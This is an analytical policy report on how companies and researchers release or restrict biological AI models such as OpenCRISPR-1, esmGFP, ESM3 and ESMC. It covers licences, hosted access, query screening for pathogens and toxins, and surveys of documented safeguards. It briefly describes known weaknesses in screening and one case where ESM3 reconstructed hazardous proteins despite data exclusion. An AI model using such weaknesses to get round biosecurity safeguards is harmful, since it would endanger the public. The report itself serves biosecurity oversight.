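Profluent had therefore withheld less in 2024 than its form might suggest. Anyone could download ProGen2 and train it further, and *PRO-LDM*, a paper on another protein model, did so with fluorescent proteins. But outsiders did not have the Atlas or the models Profluent had trained on it.

Profluent had already announced the larger ProGen3 models when it opened the Atlas. Like Generate Biomedicines with Chroma, it was publishing work it had already moved beyond. Profluent said in its press release that opening the Atlas would widen access to gene editing, and mentioned no new finding about risk. On the change test, this points to a commercial reason for the earlier secrecy. However, Nature expects its authors to share data and code where they can, so Profluent may have opened this material partly to get the paper published.

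Drug companies can use OpenCRISPR-1 commercially for free, but the modelling code, which can be used to design similar molecules, is licensed for non-commercial use only. Profluent set the same limit on *Protein2PAM models and training data*, a release of models that predict which DNA sites a CRISPR protein can recognise.

### The terms for using the molecule

Scientists can read the sequence of OpenCRISPR-1 in the preprint or order DNA encoding it from Addgene, a non-profit that supplies laboratories. In the Q&A in *Gene Editing*, Profluent says that anyone who wants to use OpenCRISPR-1 in a commercial therapy must sign a licence.

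Applicants enter their organisation, work email address, country and intended use in the form. The links to the sequence and the licence's main terms appear as soon as they submit it, so nobody checks the answers first. Profluent also asks for a phone number and how the applicant heard about OpenCRISPR, which would be more useful for sales than for safety.

Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that examined the terms, says they forbid use for any "Restricted Purpose". This includes germline editing (changes that a person's descendants would inherit), producing plants that can't reproduce, and anything scientists or doctors generally consider unethical. The last item is vague, but it would presumably cover biological weapons.

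On the coverage test, these bans look like a sincere attempt to prevent harm, since Profluent doesn't earn anything from them. It probably gave up little by imposing them, though. The Broad Institute, a research centre that owns important CRISPR patents, also refuses to license its tools for human germline editing, according to its *Licensing gene editing systems*. A company that allowed germline editing would have stood out and might have alarmed partners.

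Profluent also asks users to let it name them publicly and to report when a product reaches clinical trials or the market. It doesn't ask for reports of accidents or suspicious requests. The information it does request would be useful mainly as publicity, although Profluent could also use news of a trial to find safety data.

Profluent has applied for a patent on OpenCRISPR-1, even though it gives the molecule away. Copyright probably doesn't protect a protein sequence, as Mishcon de Reya explains, so without a patent Profluent would have no obvious way to stop someone who copied the sequence from the preprint and never signed the licence. A patent would let it enforce the ban on germline editing, at least in countries that granted one. It would also let Profluent charge users who hadn't already secured free terms.

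Air Street Press, a Profluent investor's publication, promised in *Introducing OpenCRISPR* that there would be no upfront fees, milestone payments or royalties, "now or ever". An investor's article doesn't bind Profluent, so a company planning a medicine around OpenCRISPR-1 should check that its signed licence includes the same terms.

### What "open source" means for a protein

The term "open source" comes from software, where it means that anyone can read, change and share a program's code and use it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the main definition, rejects licences that exclude particular fields of use. Mishcon de Reya concludes that a condition like Profluent's ban on germline editing would fail this definition. The ban may be wise, but it makes "open source" a loose description.

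The fact that the model is private is a weaker objection to the label, because programmers can write open-source software with private tools. A scientist who has a protein's sequence can make, use and alter the protein. OpenCRISPR-1 is open in this sense, but without the model, scientists can't redesign it as Profluent did, by generating thousands of alternatives and choosing among them.

Biologists have tried other ways of sharing. The BioBricks Foundation offers a standard agreement for exchanging biological materials with no restrictions on use. BiOS licenses patented gene-transfer methods on condition that users share their improvements. Mishcon de Reya suggests that the field needs its own definition of an "open sequence", and perhaps a separate "sequence-available" label for proteins that people can read about but use only under certain conditions. OpenCRISPR-1 would fit the "sequence-available"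 label better.

### The commercial case for giving a molecule away

Profluent has openly stated most of its commercial reasons. At launch, its chief business officer, Hilary Eaton, said the company planned to partner with research institutions and drug developers, according to Fierce Biotech's *Profluent combines LLMs and CRISPR for open-source AI gene editing project*. The company's launch post called OpenCRISPR-1 "just the tip of the iceberg". Its website calls the free release one of the "byproducts" of its design work and invites anyone who needs a customised editor to get in touch.

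A free editor is a good advertisement because customers can test it before they pay for anything. They also report problems, and Madani said in Freethink's *New AI generates CRISPR proteins unlike any seen in nature* that Profluent welcomed feedback on how the editor performed for other users. Profluent said in a press release that tens of thousands of researchers had accessed the sequence by July 2025. In the same release, Eaton described the company as becoming a "one-stop-shop for customized gene editors". That December, Profluent announced a collaboration with Ensoma, which wanted AI-designed editors for blood stem cells. Outsiders can't tell whether the free molecule helped win that deal.

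Patents on CRISPR make a free editor more attractive. Businesses generally have to pay to use SpCas9, and a cheaper substitute that fits their existing methods could save them a lot. The savings depend on whether the older patents also cover OpenCRISPR-1. A protein can differ from SpCas9 at hundreds of positions and still fall under a patent that describes a general way of editing DNA. A company would need legal advice before relying on the difference.

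Profluent gave up possible licence fees, but probably little else. Madani told Freethink that the company had "so many generated proteins to choose from". If a patent application went ahead, the sequence would eventually have become public anyway. Even if the company gave up a lot of money, it did so by sharing the editor, which is little evidence of whether it was concerned about misuse.

### The safety case for keeping the model

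Someone worried about misuse could also favour publishing a molecule and withholding the model that designed it. A single protein has a fixed sequence, so its hazard is bounded and scientists can study its effects before deciding whether it is safe to share. A general protein model can produce an enormous number of untested proteins, some of which might be toxic, so its hazard depends on what users ask for.

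A bounded hazard can still be large, since a single potent toxin could kill many people. The argument therefore works only if the developer chooses a harmless molecule. OpenCRISPR-1 is also unusual because it is programmable, and what it does to a cell depends on the guide RNA. Its marginal risk, in Bengio and colleagues' terms, is low mainly because SpCas9 is already widely available and can do almost the same things.

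Profluent has stated only a small part of this argument. It says in its Q&A that ethical and safe use was the main reason for requiring a licence. It doesn't give safety as a reason for keeping the model, either there, on the request form or in the launch post.

The argument would also have been a poor explanation for why Profluent withheld its specialised models in 2024. Those models generated CRISPR proteins, and the more general ProGen2 was already public, so someone trying to design a toxin would probably have got more help from ProGen2. The specialised models might have produced gene editors with unexpected properties, but the people most likely to want them were Profluent's competitors.

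The safety argument is more plausible for the largest ProGen3 model, because that model covers many kinds of protein and outsiders can't download it. Profluent could have had this concern without mentioning it. Its gene-editing release doesn't show whether it did, since a company indifferent to misuse would also publish one good molecule and keep its best model for partners.

### EvolutionaryScale's glowing protein

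EvolutionaryScale did something similar with esmGFP, the fluorescent protein it used to demonstrate ESM3. It published the protein's sequence but kept the weights of the model that designed it. Addgene's listing for Hayes offers DNA for both esmGFP and B8, the dim protein from which the team developed it. The bounded-hazard argument is easy to accept here because laboratories have used glowing proteins for decades, and another one gives an attacker nothing useful.

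Anyone with the DNA can check that esmGFP glows, and a protein database is enough to check how far its sequence differs from those of known fluorescent proteins. EvolutionaryScale said that generating the protein was equivalent to simulating more than 500 million years of evolution. This is the best-known claim about esmGFP, and it is harder to test. The company estimated the figure from how quickly natural fluorescent proteins have diverged from one another. It reflects how different esmGFP is from its relatives, and no experiment on the protein could confirm that evolution would have taken that long to produce it.

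Outsiders could learn more about ESM3 than about Profluent's private models, because EvolutionaryScale also offered hosted access. The *PRO-LDM* team used this service to generate their own fluorescent proteins with the medium-sized ESM3, so they could see how the model responded to a task they had chosen. But the version they used has "2024-08" in its name, which suggests that it was newer than the one behind esmGFP, announced in June 2024, so they may not have tested the same weights.

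### What a published molecule lets others check

Other laboratories have confirmed that OpenCRISPR-1 works. In *AI-designed OpenCRISPR-1 enables efficient targeted mutagenesis and prime editing in rice*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) used it to disable three genes that make rice vulnerable to bacterial blight. When they targeted all three at once, OpenCRISPR-1 mutated them in 90%, 86% and 98% of the plants, while SpCas9 reached 100% for each. The edited plants resisted the disease and passed the mutations to their offspring. The team also built a version that makes precise changes to DNA, and it produced fewer unwanted edits than the SpCas9 equivalent at two of the four sites tested.

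These results are good evidence about the molecule, and the scientists who produced them reported no competing financial interests. The results don't confirm Profluent's accuracy figures for human cells, which would need a separate test.

They are much weaker evidence about the model. Profluent chose OpenCRISPR-1 because it was the best of 209 designs, and a poor model can produce one good protein if its owner tests enough of them. Suppose that only 1 in 200 of a model's designs works. The chance of finding at least one success among 209 is

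1 − 0.995²⁰⁹ = 65%

A model whose designs work 60% of the time would be almost certain to produce at least one success in 209 designs, but a model with a 1-in-200 success rate would also have about a 65% chance. Someone who starts from even odds and sees only the successful molecule should therefore consider the good model just 1.5 times as likely as the poor one. The number of active designs is much stronger evidence, because the poor model would practically never produce 131 out of 209.

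Profluent also reported that, given one active and one inactive protein, its model would score the active one higher about 82% of the time. If the model can predict which designs will work, scientists can avoid making many that fail, which is worth more to a drug company than any single editor. Outsiders need both the model's weights and the full test results to check the figure. They could also train ProGen2 on the Atlas and see whether it designs working editors as often as Profluent reported.

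No test of OpenCRISPR-1 or esmGFP could show whether the models that designed them can also design a toxin, or whether the developers removed hazardous sequences from the training data. Companies naturally choose useful and harmless molecules to publish, so outsiders would learn almost nothing about a model's most dangerous abilities even from many such releases.

A developer could make its claims about useful abilities easier to check without releasing the model's weights. Before starting laboratory work, it could deposit the full list of designs it planned to test, and later publish every result, including the failures. Other laboratories could then remake and test a random sample of the designs to check the reported success rate. The commercial objection is that competitors could use the same results to train their own models. A safety objection would be much harder to make for gene editors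 or fluorescent proteins.

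## Hosted access and the screening of queries

Outsiders learn more about a model when they can give it their own tasks. A hosted service allows this while the company keeps the weights, along with controls it would lose if it released the model for download. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, says access control is already common for both language models and biological tools.

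A business would want the same controls even if its model were harmless.

| Control | Use for safety | Use for business |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Find out who is asking | Send bills and keep out competitors |
| Checks on queries and outputs | Block requests involving dangerous pathogens or toxins | Spot attempts to copy the model |
| Logs | Investigate suspicious behaviour | Charge for use and collect training data |
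| Closing accounts | Stop a suspected attacker | Stop someone who hasn't paid or is building a rival |

EvolutionaryScale declared its hosted service, Forge, to be confidential information in its terms for free use. Users had to protect it as carefully as they protected their own secrets and could not use automated tools to extract outputs in bulk.

Accounts and logs are therefore weak evidence of a company's motives, and it is more useful to know what the company looks for in them. Billing does not require checking whether a sequence resembles a toxin, so a company that pays for this check is probably concerned about misuse, or about being blamed for it.

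### How a screen works

The simplest check is to compare the keywords that a user gives a model, such as ESM3, with a list of terms for dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most queries to a protein model are strings of amino acids, though, so the screening software also has to compare sequences. It measures how closely a submitted or generated protein resembles those on a list of concern and flags any above a chosen level of similarity. A person can then examine the flagged case, ask the user about the work, and allow or refuse the request.

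Sequence matches can be misleading. The post *securemaxx a lightweight sequence screening tool for agents* explains that a pathogen can closely resemble relatives that pose little risk to people, so searching a general database gives ambiguous results. Searching a curated list of regulated pathogens and toxins instead reduces this problem. Signature Science's *Supporting the Development of Biosecurity Best Practices in a Changing Regulatory Environment* adds that companies screening DNA orders need to know what a sequence does in its original organism. Dangerous viruses also contain proteins that do routine jobs, and one of these may be harmless by itself.

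Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries a month, of which 10 come from people with harmful plans. The screen catches 90% of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 9 harmful queries and about 1,000 harmless ones, and the chance that a flagged query is harmful is

9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) = 0.9%

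If each review takes 15 minutes, staff will spend about 250 hours a month reviewing queries, nearly all of them from honest scientists. The company could flag only closer matches, but then it would miss more of the harmful queries.

Vetting users improves screening more. Suppose 90% of the false alarms come from a few laboratories that study viruses or antitoxins, and the company checks and approves those laboratories in advance. If none of the harmful queries come from them, reviewers are left with 9 harmful queries and 100 harmless ones, and the chance that a flagged query is harmful rises to about 8%. All these figures are invented for illustration.

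Newly designed proteins are harder to judge than natural ones. Comparing sequences works because proteins with similar sequences usually do similar things, but EBRC warns that AI tools could generate hazardous sequences that share no similarity with known ones. A low similarity score is then weak evidence of either safety or danger, since most unfamiliar designs will be harmless or won't work at all. The screener would have to predict a protein's function from its sequence, and EBRC recommends public funding for research on models that can do this. Laboratories would still have to test the predictions, and few could do so safely for a suspected toxin.

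The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has developed a way to screen what users submit to protein design tools. NTI's *Risky Business* describes the method as the first of its kind, so nobody has much experience with how well such screens work.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system that relies less on the sequences and is modelled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. Universities and other research institutions would vouch for their scientists. Software would screen outputs for similarity to known hazards and for likely function, and the service would watch for behaviour that didn't fit a user's declared research. Someone who claimed to study plant enzymes but kept designing proteins to bind human targets would attract attention even if no sequence matched a list of known hazards.

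### What companies document about their own services

EvolutionaryScale had much of the information it would have needed for such checks. Scientists who applied to Forge described what they wanted to do, and under the 2025 terms they had to keep to it. The company could limit the access of anyone who didn't. It also stored every input and output, so it could review a user's past work.

The terms don't mention automatic screening or say who would review a suspicious query. EvolutionaryScale may have screened queries without announcing it. Even if it didn't, it had a commercial reason to store them, because it had the right to train models on them.

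Any checks on Forge may not have covered customers who bought ESMC through SageMaker, because the model ran inside their own Amazon accounts. The paid agreement allowed EvolutionaryScale to collect "usage information" but didn't specify whether this included customers' sequences. It doesn't mention a screen either, though the company may have packaged one with the model.

The agreement lists ESMC 6B among the models for sale on SageMaker, but not among those that businesses could license on Forge. Businesses therefore got the strongest ESMC model through the channel where EvolutionaryScale was least likely to see how they used it. That would have suited drug companies, which want privacy. It also suggests that monitoring use was not EvolutionaryScale's main reason for keeping the weights private, though the company might still have wanted to prevent copying for safety or commercial reasons.

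Google DeepMind's free website for AlphaFold 3 limited users more visibly. According to EBRC, they could submit ten jobs a day and choose small molecules only from a preset list. The list would have hindered someone testing a new poison, but it would equally have hindered anyone designing a new drug, which is the business of DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic. The list is therefore ambiguous on the coverage test. A group of scientists complained in an open letter to *Nature* that the limits kept them from evaluating the model properly.

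Biohub has published more about its screening. It moved the hosted service from Forge to its own platform, and says that guardrails there detect and restrict keywords and sequences "corresponding to controlled pathogens and toxins". Researchers whose work is affected can fill in a short form, Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, and may wait up to 30 days for a decision. That would be a long time during an outbreak, but the form lets honest users request access when the guardrails block their work by mistake, and it doesn't mention a fee.

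Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Biohub links queries and submitted sequences to the person who sent them. It may also store the outputs, and it sets no fixed date for deleting any of these records. It may disclose personal information to the authorities, or to others if it believes this is necessary to help prevent death or serious injury. The records would be useful in an investigation, but scientists with unpublished discoveries might prefer a fixed deletion date.

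Outsiders may find it hard to learn how well the safeguards work. Biohub's acceptable use policy forbids testing the service's safeguards for "any purpose that could enable misuse or harm". A well-meaning researcher looking for weaknesses might reasonably worry that this covers their work, because a list of weaknesses could help an attacker. Biohub could invite selected testers and publish how often the screen flags hazardous and harmless queries, without publishing the queries.

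### A screened service beside a free download

People who download ESMC 6B or ESMFold2 can run them without Biohub's screen. Other companies can also offer the models, and the MIT licence doesn't require them to copy Biohub's guardrails. Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, plans to add ESMFold2 to its platform, according to Benchling's *Behind the Model*, an interview with Biohub's Sal Candido.

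For these models, the screen mainly affects people who can't run them themselves. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, point out that not everyone can use an open model, because running one takes computers and technical skill. A hosted service removes much of that difficulty for honest and dishonest users alike. Some of the experts they interviewed said that hosting, combined with basic checks on users, can help keep out chatbots and other automated agents. The screen also keeps Biohub from producing a dangerous design on its own computers, which would be embarrassing even if the user could have made it elsewhere.

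The screen matters more for the 7- and 98-billion-parameter ESM3 models, because Biohub has not published their weights. If the guardrails cover every model on the platform, as Biohub's description suggests, users have no unscreened copy of either. Their training data almost certainly also included viral proteins.

Biohub earns nothing by blocking queries on a free service, and it has to pay someone to review requests for wider access, so the screening is modest evidence that it is really concerned about misuse. But Biohub would not have published ESMC 6B if it thought the model was very dangerous. The guardrails on that model look like an inexpensive precaution against a risk that Biohub considers small.

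### Customers who want their queries kept secret

A drug company's queries can reveal which disease it is working on, which protein it has chosen as a target and which molecules look promising. It may not have applied for patents on any of them yet. A service has to examine the sequences in those queries to screen them, so some of its best customers have the strongest reason to object to screening.

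Boltz makes several promises that should reassure such customers. Its models are available through Benchling, and under Benchling's *Third-Party Model Terms* (2026), Boltz processes what customers submit only to produce their results "and for no other purpose". It keeps queries and results for at most 30 days and doesn't train on them. It may record how often customers use the models, but may not derive those records from the content of the queries. Read literally, these terms would not allow Boltz to check whether a sequence resembles a toxin. That hardly matters for Boltz-2, since anyone can download the weights, but it would be a serious gap in a service for a dangerous model.

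A contract can promise confidentiality and still allow safety checks. Benchling says in its *AI Service Terms* that it won't train models on customers' data without permission, but may access queries and results to enforce its terms and keep the platform safe. A protein-design service could make a narrower promise, under which software screens every query, a small safety team sees the flagged ones, and nobody in research or sales sees any. The service would also have to decide how long to keep queries. Deleting everything after 30 days would protect customers, but it would also destroy the record of a harmful project that took several months. The service could keep flagged queries longer than the rest.

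Technical methods can reduce how much customer data the service receives. The screen could run inside the customer's cloud account, next to the model, and report only flagged cases. Carter and Butchello mention a related arrangement in which users work with a model's weights on protected computers that prevent them from exporting the model. Cryptographers have also developed ways for two parties to find matching entries in their lists without showing each other the rest. These methods work best for exact matches, so they would help less with new designs.

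NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggests moving part of the check to the point when a user orders DNA. The design tool would attach a cryptographically signed record of how the user produced a design, and DNA manufacturers could consult it when they screened the order. A drug company might then keep thousands of discarded designs private and reveal information only about the few it wanted to make. The method works only while the owner of the design tool controls the tool.

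Scientists, like companies, may want to keep some information private. One expert told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation. Others thought that foreign scientists might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government. To get honest answers about research, a service has to persuade users that it won't use those answers against them.

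### The NTI framework for managed access

Carter and Butchello's framework, which NTI published in January 2026, offers a benchmark for these services. They developed it from interviews with tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and revised it after a workshop in September 2025. The framework has four levels of risk, and its requirements get stricter as the risk rises. From the second level up, it requires less vetting of users for a hosted tool than for a download of the same tool, because the owner of a hosted tool can oversee how people use it.

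| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one gene-therapy virus to escape immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
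| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Carter and Butchello suggest that developers check an email address or phone number, and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group, to establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate. If users also need a reason for access, the developer would confirm their identity more firmly, for example by video call or from a government document, and look for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. If users need a specific project, the developer would examine the plans and might check a grant or call a colleague. Carter and Butchello expect developers to adapt these suggestions.

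A tool moves up the scale if it can help with a recognised kind of misuse, such as making a toxin more harmful. It may also move up if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms, but the company's revenue is not a factor.

Biohub's release of ESMC 6B was less strict than the framework suggests. The model resembles the example for level 2. At that level, anyone could use the model on a hosted service, but they would have to show an affiliation to get the weights. Biohub lets anyone download the weights. However, Carter and Butchello wrote their examples for developers who can't carry out a full risk assessment, and Biohub had assessed its models before release.

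ESM3 might belong at level 3, because it works across many kinds of protein and laboratory tests have confirmed at least one very unusual design. Forge's application process would have been about right for a level 3 model but stricter than necessary for a level 2 model. The framework therefore gives some support to a safety reason for that process, but it would also have required EvolutionaryScale to identify SageMaker customers and oversee their use.

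Vetting and hosting are expensive because developers have to pay for computing, software maintenance, legal advice and staff to check users. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide free or cheap hosting to developers who follow suitable procedures. Until that happens, even a sincere developer may have to charge for access.

EBRC thinks managed access is not yet the right precaution for biological design tools. Academics build many of them and usually can't afford to run a hosted service. Experts haven't defined the threats clearly enough to say which tools need hosting, and developers aren't well placed to judge which users are trustworthy. Scientists who can't download a model often can't train it further for a particular task. But EBRC wants US national laboratories to prepare secure hosting for more dangerous models in future.

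Carter and Butchello answer some of these points. They expect few tools to reach the two highest levels, and note that some hosted services let users train a model further without seeing its weights. They also acknowledge that measures of legitimacy tend to favour scientists at rich, established institutions. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria for users elsewhere, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision.

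### Telling a safety gate from a paywall

Both a safety gate and a paywall would have accounts, access keys, usage logs and limits on sharing. The table lists five other elements that a genuine safety gate would have but a business interested only in payment would not need. Most of these elements come directly from the framework. The entries show only what the companies have documented.

| Element | EvolutionaryScale, 2025 | Biohub, 2026 | Boltz through Benchling, 2026 |
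|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed risk determines the level of access | Not documented for the larger models | Yes, for ESMC and ESMFold2 | Not in the terms |
| Users explain their purpose or show an affiliation | Yes on Forge; not documented on SageMaker | On request, for restricted keywords and sequences | Not in the terms |
| Someone checks queries for pathogens and toxins | Not documented | Yes | The terms leave little room for it |
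| Legitimate scientists can use the service without paying | Yes, for non-commercial work | Yes | They need Benchling credits |
| Blocked users can ask for wider access | Not documented | Yes | Not in the terms |

Biohub's platform comes closest to a safety gate, although it mostly serves models that people can also download. Forge had some elements of a safety gate, but they applied mainly to non-paying scientists. The Boltz service looks like an ordinary commercial product, which is reasonable because its owner has largely made the models public.

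A paywall can still reduce risk. Carter and Butchello list several companies that host biological models commercially, such as Neurosnap and Tamarind Bio. These companies didn't build their services to prevent misuse, but knowing who their customers are may help prevent it. A company can also add the cheapest safety measures for show, such as a list of forbidden keywords, which costs very little and may never lose the company a sale.

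Refusing paying customers because of what they want to design would be better evidence of a safety motive. A company could publish how many queries its screen flagged each year, how many a person reviewed, and how many it refused, with separate totals for paying and non-paying users. These figures would not reveal customers' sequences or help anyone get past the screen.

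## Surveys of safeguards and access across biological AI models

Biohub's query screen is unusual. Epoch AI surveyed biological AI models in 2026 and found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of them. The survey covers too many models to examine the motives behind each release, but it can help show whether developers generally restrict their most dangerous models. If they do, concern about misuse probably influences releases across the field.

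### How Epoch AI counted safeguards

Epoch AI searched for papers describing biology models released since about September 2024 and found roughly 34,000 candidates. One language model filtered out the irrelevant papers, and another extracted each biology model's size, accessibility and safeguards from the rest, producing a database of 1,196 models. Researchers annotated by hand 72 models that they considered notable, for example because they had appeared in *Nature* or *Science* or were often cited. They also checked every entry that reported a safeguard, which could catch safeguards recorded by mistake but not those the language model had missed.

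The database includes frontier language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the general-purpose systems behind the leading chatbots. Epoch AI reports safeguards for 95% of these and 1.4% of the rest. It gives the 1.4% figure once for all the other models and once in a passage about notable models. Only the first use fits the other numbers, because the database has about 50 notable models besides the frontier language models, and even one with a safeguard would be 2%.

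The published percentages imply the counts in this table, provided that every frontier language model is also on the notable list.

| Group | Models | With a documented safeguard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models | 22 | 21 | 95% |
| Other notable models | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| All remaining models | 1,124 | 13 | 1.2% |

Documented risk assessments are about as rare. Roughly 30 models, or 2.5% of the total, have one. Of those, 60% are frontier language models, which leaves about 12 assessments among more than 1,170 biological models. Only 2.3% of models have a reported test for a dangerous ability.

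Epoch AI told its language model to count only concrete actions, not statements that the benefits of release outweigh the risks. This rule is sensible for studying motives, because developers can make such statements without committing to anything.

However, the same instructions had no category for limits on who may use a model, even though Epoch AI's general definition of a safeguard includes such limits. Epoch AI reports them for 62% of the frontier language models that have safeguards. If a company withheld a protein model's weights for safety, the database could therefore list the model as having no safeguard, unless a researcher corrected the entry.

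Of the 17 biological models with safeguards, 11 used techniques applied after training, six excluded hazardous data and only one filtered queries or outputs. Some used more than one method. The instructions treated query screening as a technique applied after training, so some of those 11 models may also have filtered queries.

A documented safeguard may also be ineffective. Epoch AI did not test the safeguards it counted, which include the data exclusion in the open version of ESM3. Chan and colleagues cite later tests in which researchers gave ESM3 parts of known hazardous proteins, and the model often reconstructed the rest despite the exclusion.

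### Restricted models and unpublished weights

Open weights are available for 23% of the models, but this low share is poor evidence that developers deliberately withheld the rest. Epoch AI recorded a form of access only when the paper explicitly mentioned it, so the other 77% include models whose papers didn't mention weights. Some scientists may never have uploaded the file. Many developers also share other parts of their work, as 46% of the models have public training data and 28% have public training code.

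API-only access is a better sign of deliberate restriction. It applies to 3.8% of the database, or about 45 models, some of which are probably frontier language models. The label doesn't show whether users have to pay, prove who they are, or both. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a catalogue of what developers say about biological misuse, lists paywalls and identity checks separately. With enough entries, researchers could use it to apply the payment test to many models at once.

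### The Global Risk Index

Unlike Epoch AI, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, scored how dangerous each model was, though for a smaller group, in their 2025 Global Risk Index. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment. The team scored each tool on abilities that could help with misuse, and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores.

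RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red, its category of high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

The Red tools are the 23% of leading tools that Bengio and colleagues describe as having high misuse potential. They report that 61.5% of these tools were fully open source. That is eight out of 13, so reclassifying one tool would change the figure by almost eight percentage points.

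The Index counts availability as part of the risk, so open tools are more likely to be rated Red. The share of Red tools that are open therefore doesn't show that developers are especially careless with dangerous tools. For example, developers might publish ten of 20 tools with equally dangerous abilities and withhold the other ten. If an index rated all the published tools Red but only five of the withheld ones, two-thirds of the Red tools would be open, even though danger had no influence on what developers published.

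There is also no good baseline for the 61.5% of Red tools that were fully open. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component, but that would include tools with public code and private weights, so the two figures can't be compared.

### Whether restriction follows hazard

A fairer test compares access with a hazard score based only on a tool's dangerous abilities, not its availability. If developers restricted tools according to hazard, the most hazardous would be the hardest to get. Chan and colleagues report that the Index found no correlation between dangerous abilities and access.

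This is the best available evidence on whether developers restrict access more for more hazardous tools, and it suggests that across the field they mostly don't. But with 57 tools, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.26 in either direction, so the Index could have missed a weak tendency to restrict dangerous tools.

The result is also not evidence that developers restrict tools for commercial reasons. That would require showing that access falls as commercial value rises, and neither survey measured commercial value. A simpler explanation is that many developers never make a deliberate choice. Chan and colleagues say that decisions about openness are frequently made by default rather than after a risk assessment. Academic scientists get credit for work that others can use, and journals often ask them to share it, so they may publish harmless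 and hazardous tools alike.

Bengio and colleagues give two examples of access restrictions that don't match hazard. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, a general-purpose protein design tool, to selected researchers, while anyone can download another tool that its developers built specifically to design toxins. AlphaProteo is probably worth far more to a drug company. Two hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern of restricting tools for their commercial value, but they show that the most obviously hazardous tools aren't always the restricted ones.

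### Separating companies from universities

Universities made the vast majority of the models in the Epoch AI database, so field-wide figures mainly describe academic practices and could hide a quite different pattern among companies.

In a hypothetical set of 50 tools, half are hazardous. Universities made 44, including 22 of the hazardous ones, and published them all. Companies made the other six, withholding the three hazardous ones and publishing the three harmless ones. The companies based their decisions entirely on hazard, yet the correlation between hazard and restriction across all 50 tools is only about 0.25. In a survey the size of the Index, readers could easily mistake that for no relationship.

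The closest available comparison between companies and universities is between notable models and the rest. Corporations are much more prominent among notable models, and by the counts in the table above, notable biological models were about seven times as likely as the others to have a documented safeguard. But that ratio rests on four models, one of which, Evo 2, came from a non-profit. The prominence of corporations is also partly due to frontier language models, nearly all of which come from companies. Researchers read the papers on notable models themselves but used a language model for the rest, and it may have missed safeguards that they would have noticed.

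The Index doesn't name the 57 tools it scored. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a precaution against helping someone choose a dangerous tool. Without the names, outsiders can't make a better comparison with the Index or check whether it included ESM3 or any Profluent model, or how it scored them.

The Epoch AI database is more promising. Its public version omits safeguards but lists each model's category, accessibility and, for about 72% of models, the organisation behind it. Someone could select the company models and check whether those that predict pathogens' properties are harder to access than the rest. Category is a crude measure of hazard, since a model that predicts which bacteria resist an antibiotic would count as predicting pathogens' properties but is mostly useful to doctors. Still, this would be the first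 test of the question limited to companies.

Even a clear difference between companies and universities would not show why companies restrict release, because companies also have lawyers, customers who might sue, contracts that may forbid them to share data, and more money to run a hosted service. It would be more useful to compare companies with similar finances whose models differ in hazard, or to compare one company's hazardous and harmless models.

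RAND is developing a successor to the Index that will track new tools continuously. RAND plans to publish summaries and reserve detailed assessments for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and how its developer intends to release it. A company could enter the same model twice, once as a download and once as a hosted service, and publish the dated results. That would show how much risk the company thought its restriction removed, although RAND says the calculator won't certify that a model is safe.

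### Models and safeguards that the surveys miss

Both surveys cover only models that developers have described, so they miss those that drug companies build for their own scientists and never publish. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that many tools and data from drug and biotech companies are proprietary, so access to them is already restricted. The surveys therefore undercount restricted models, especially those from companies like Isomorphic Labs and Generate Biomedicines.

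Leaving out undisclosed models could also hide restriction for safety. If a company judged a model too dangerous even to describe, the data would omit it but include a similar model that another developer published, making developers as a whole look less cautious than they are. Models kept secret purely for profit would be missing too, so the absence of secret models doesn't favour either the commercial or the safety explanation.

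Epoch AI may also have missed some published work because of cost. It couldn't retrieve 643 papers automatically, so its staff downloaded 478 of them by hand and left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy.

Some safeguards are also described outside research papers. EvolutionaryScale put its duty to disclose work on sequences of concern in its acceptable use policy, and Biohub describes its query screen on its code page. A survey limited to research papers could miss both. The 1.4% is therefore best read as the share of biological models with safeguards documented in the scientific literature. The true share must be higher, by an unknown amount.

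### Why frontier language models have more safeguards

Some of the gap between 95% and 1.4% comes from comparing the leading chatbots with every biology model described in a paper. Many of those models are probably harmless and need no safeguard. The 13 Red tools in the Index are about 1% of the 1,131 its search found, although 1,074 of those were never scored. Notable biological models are a fairer comparison, and about 8% of them have safeguards, which is still far below 95%.

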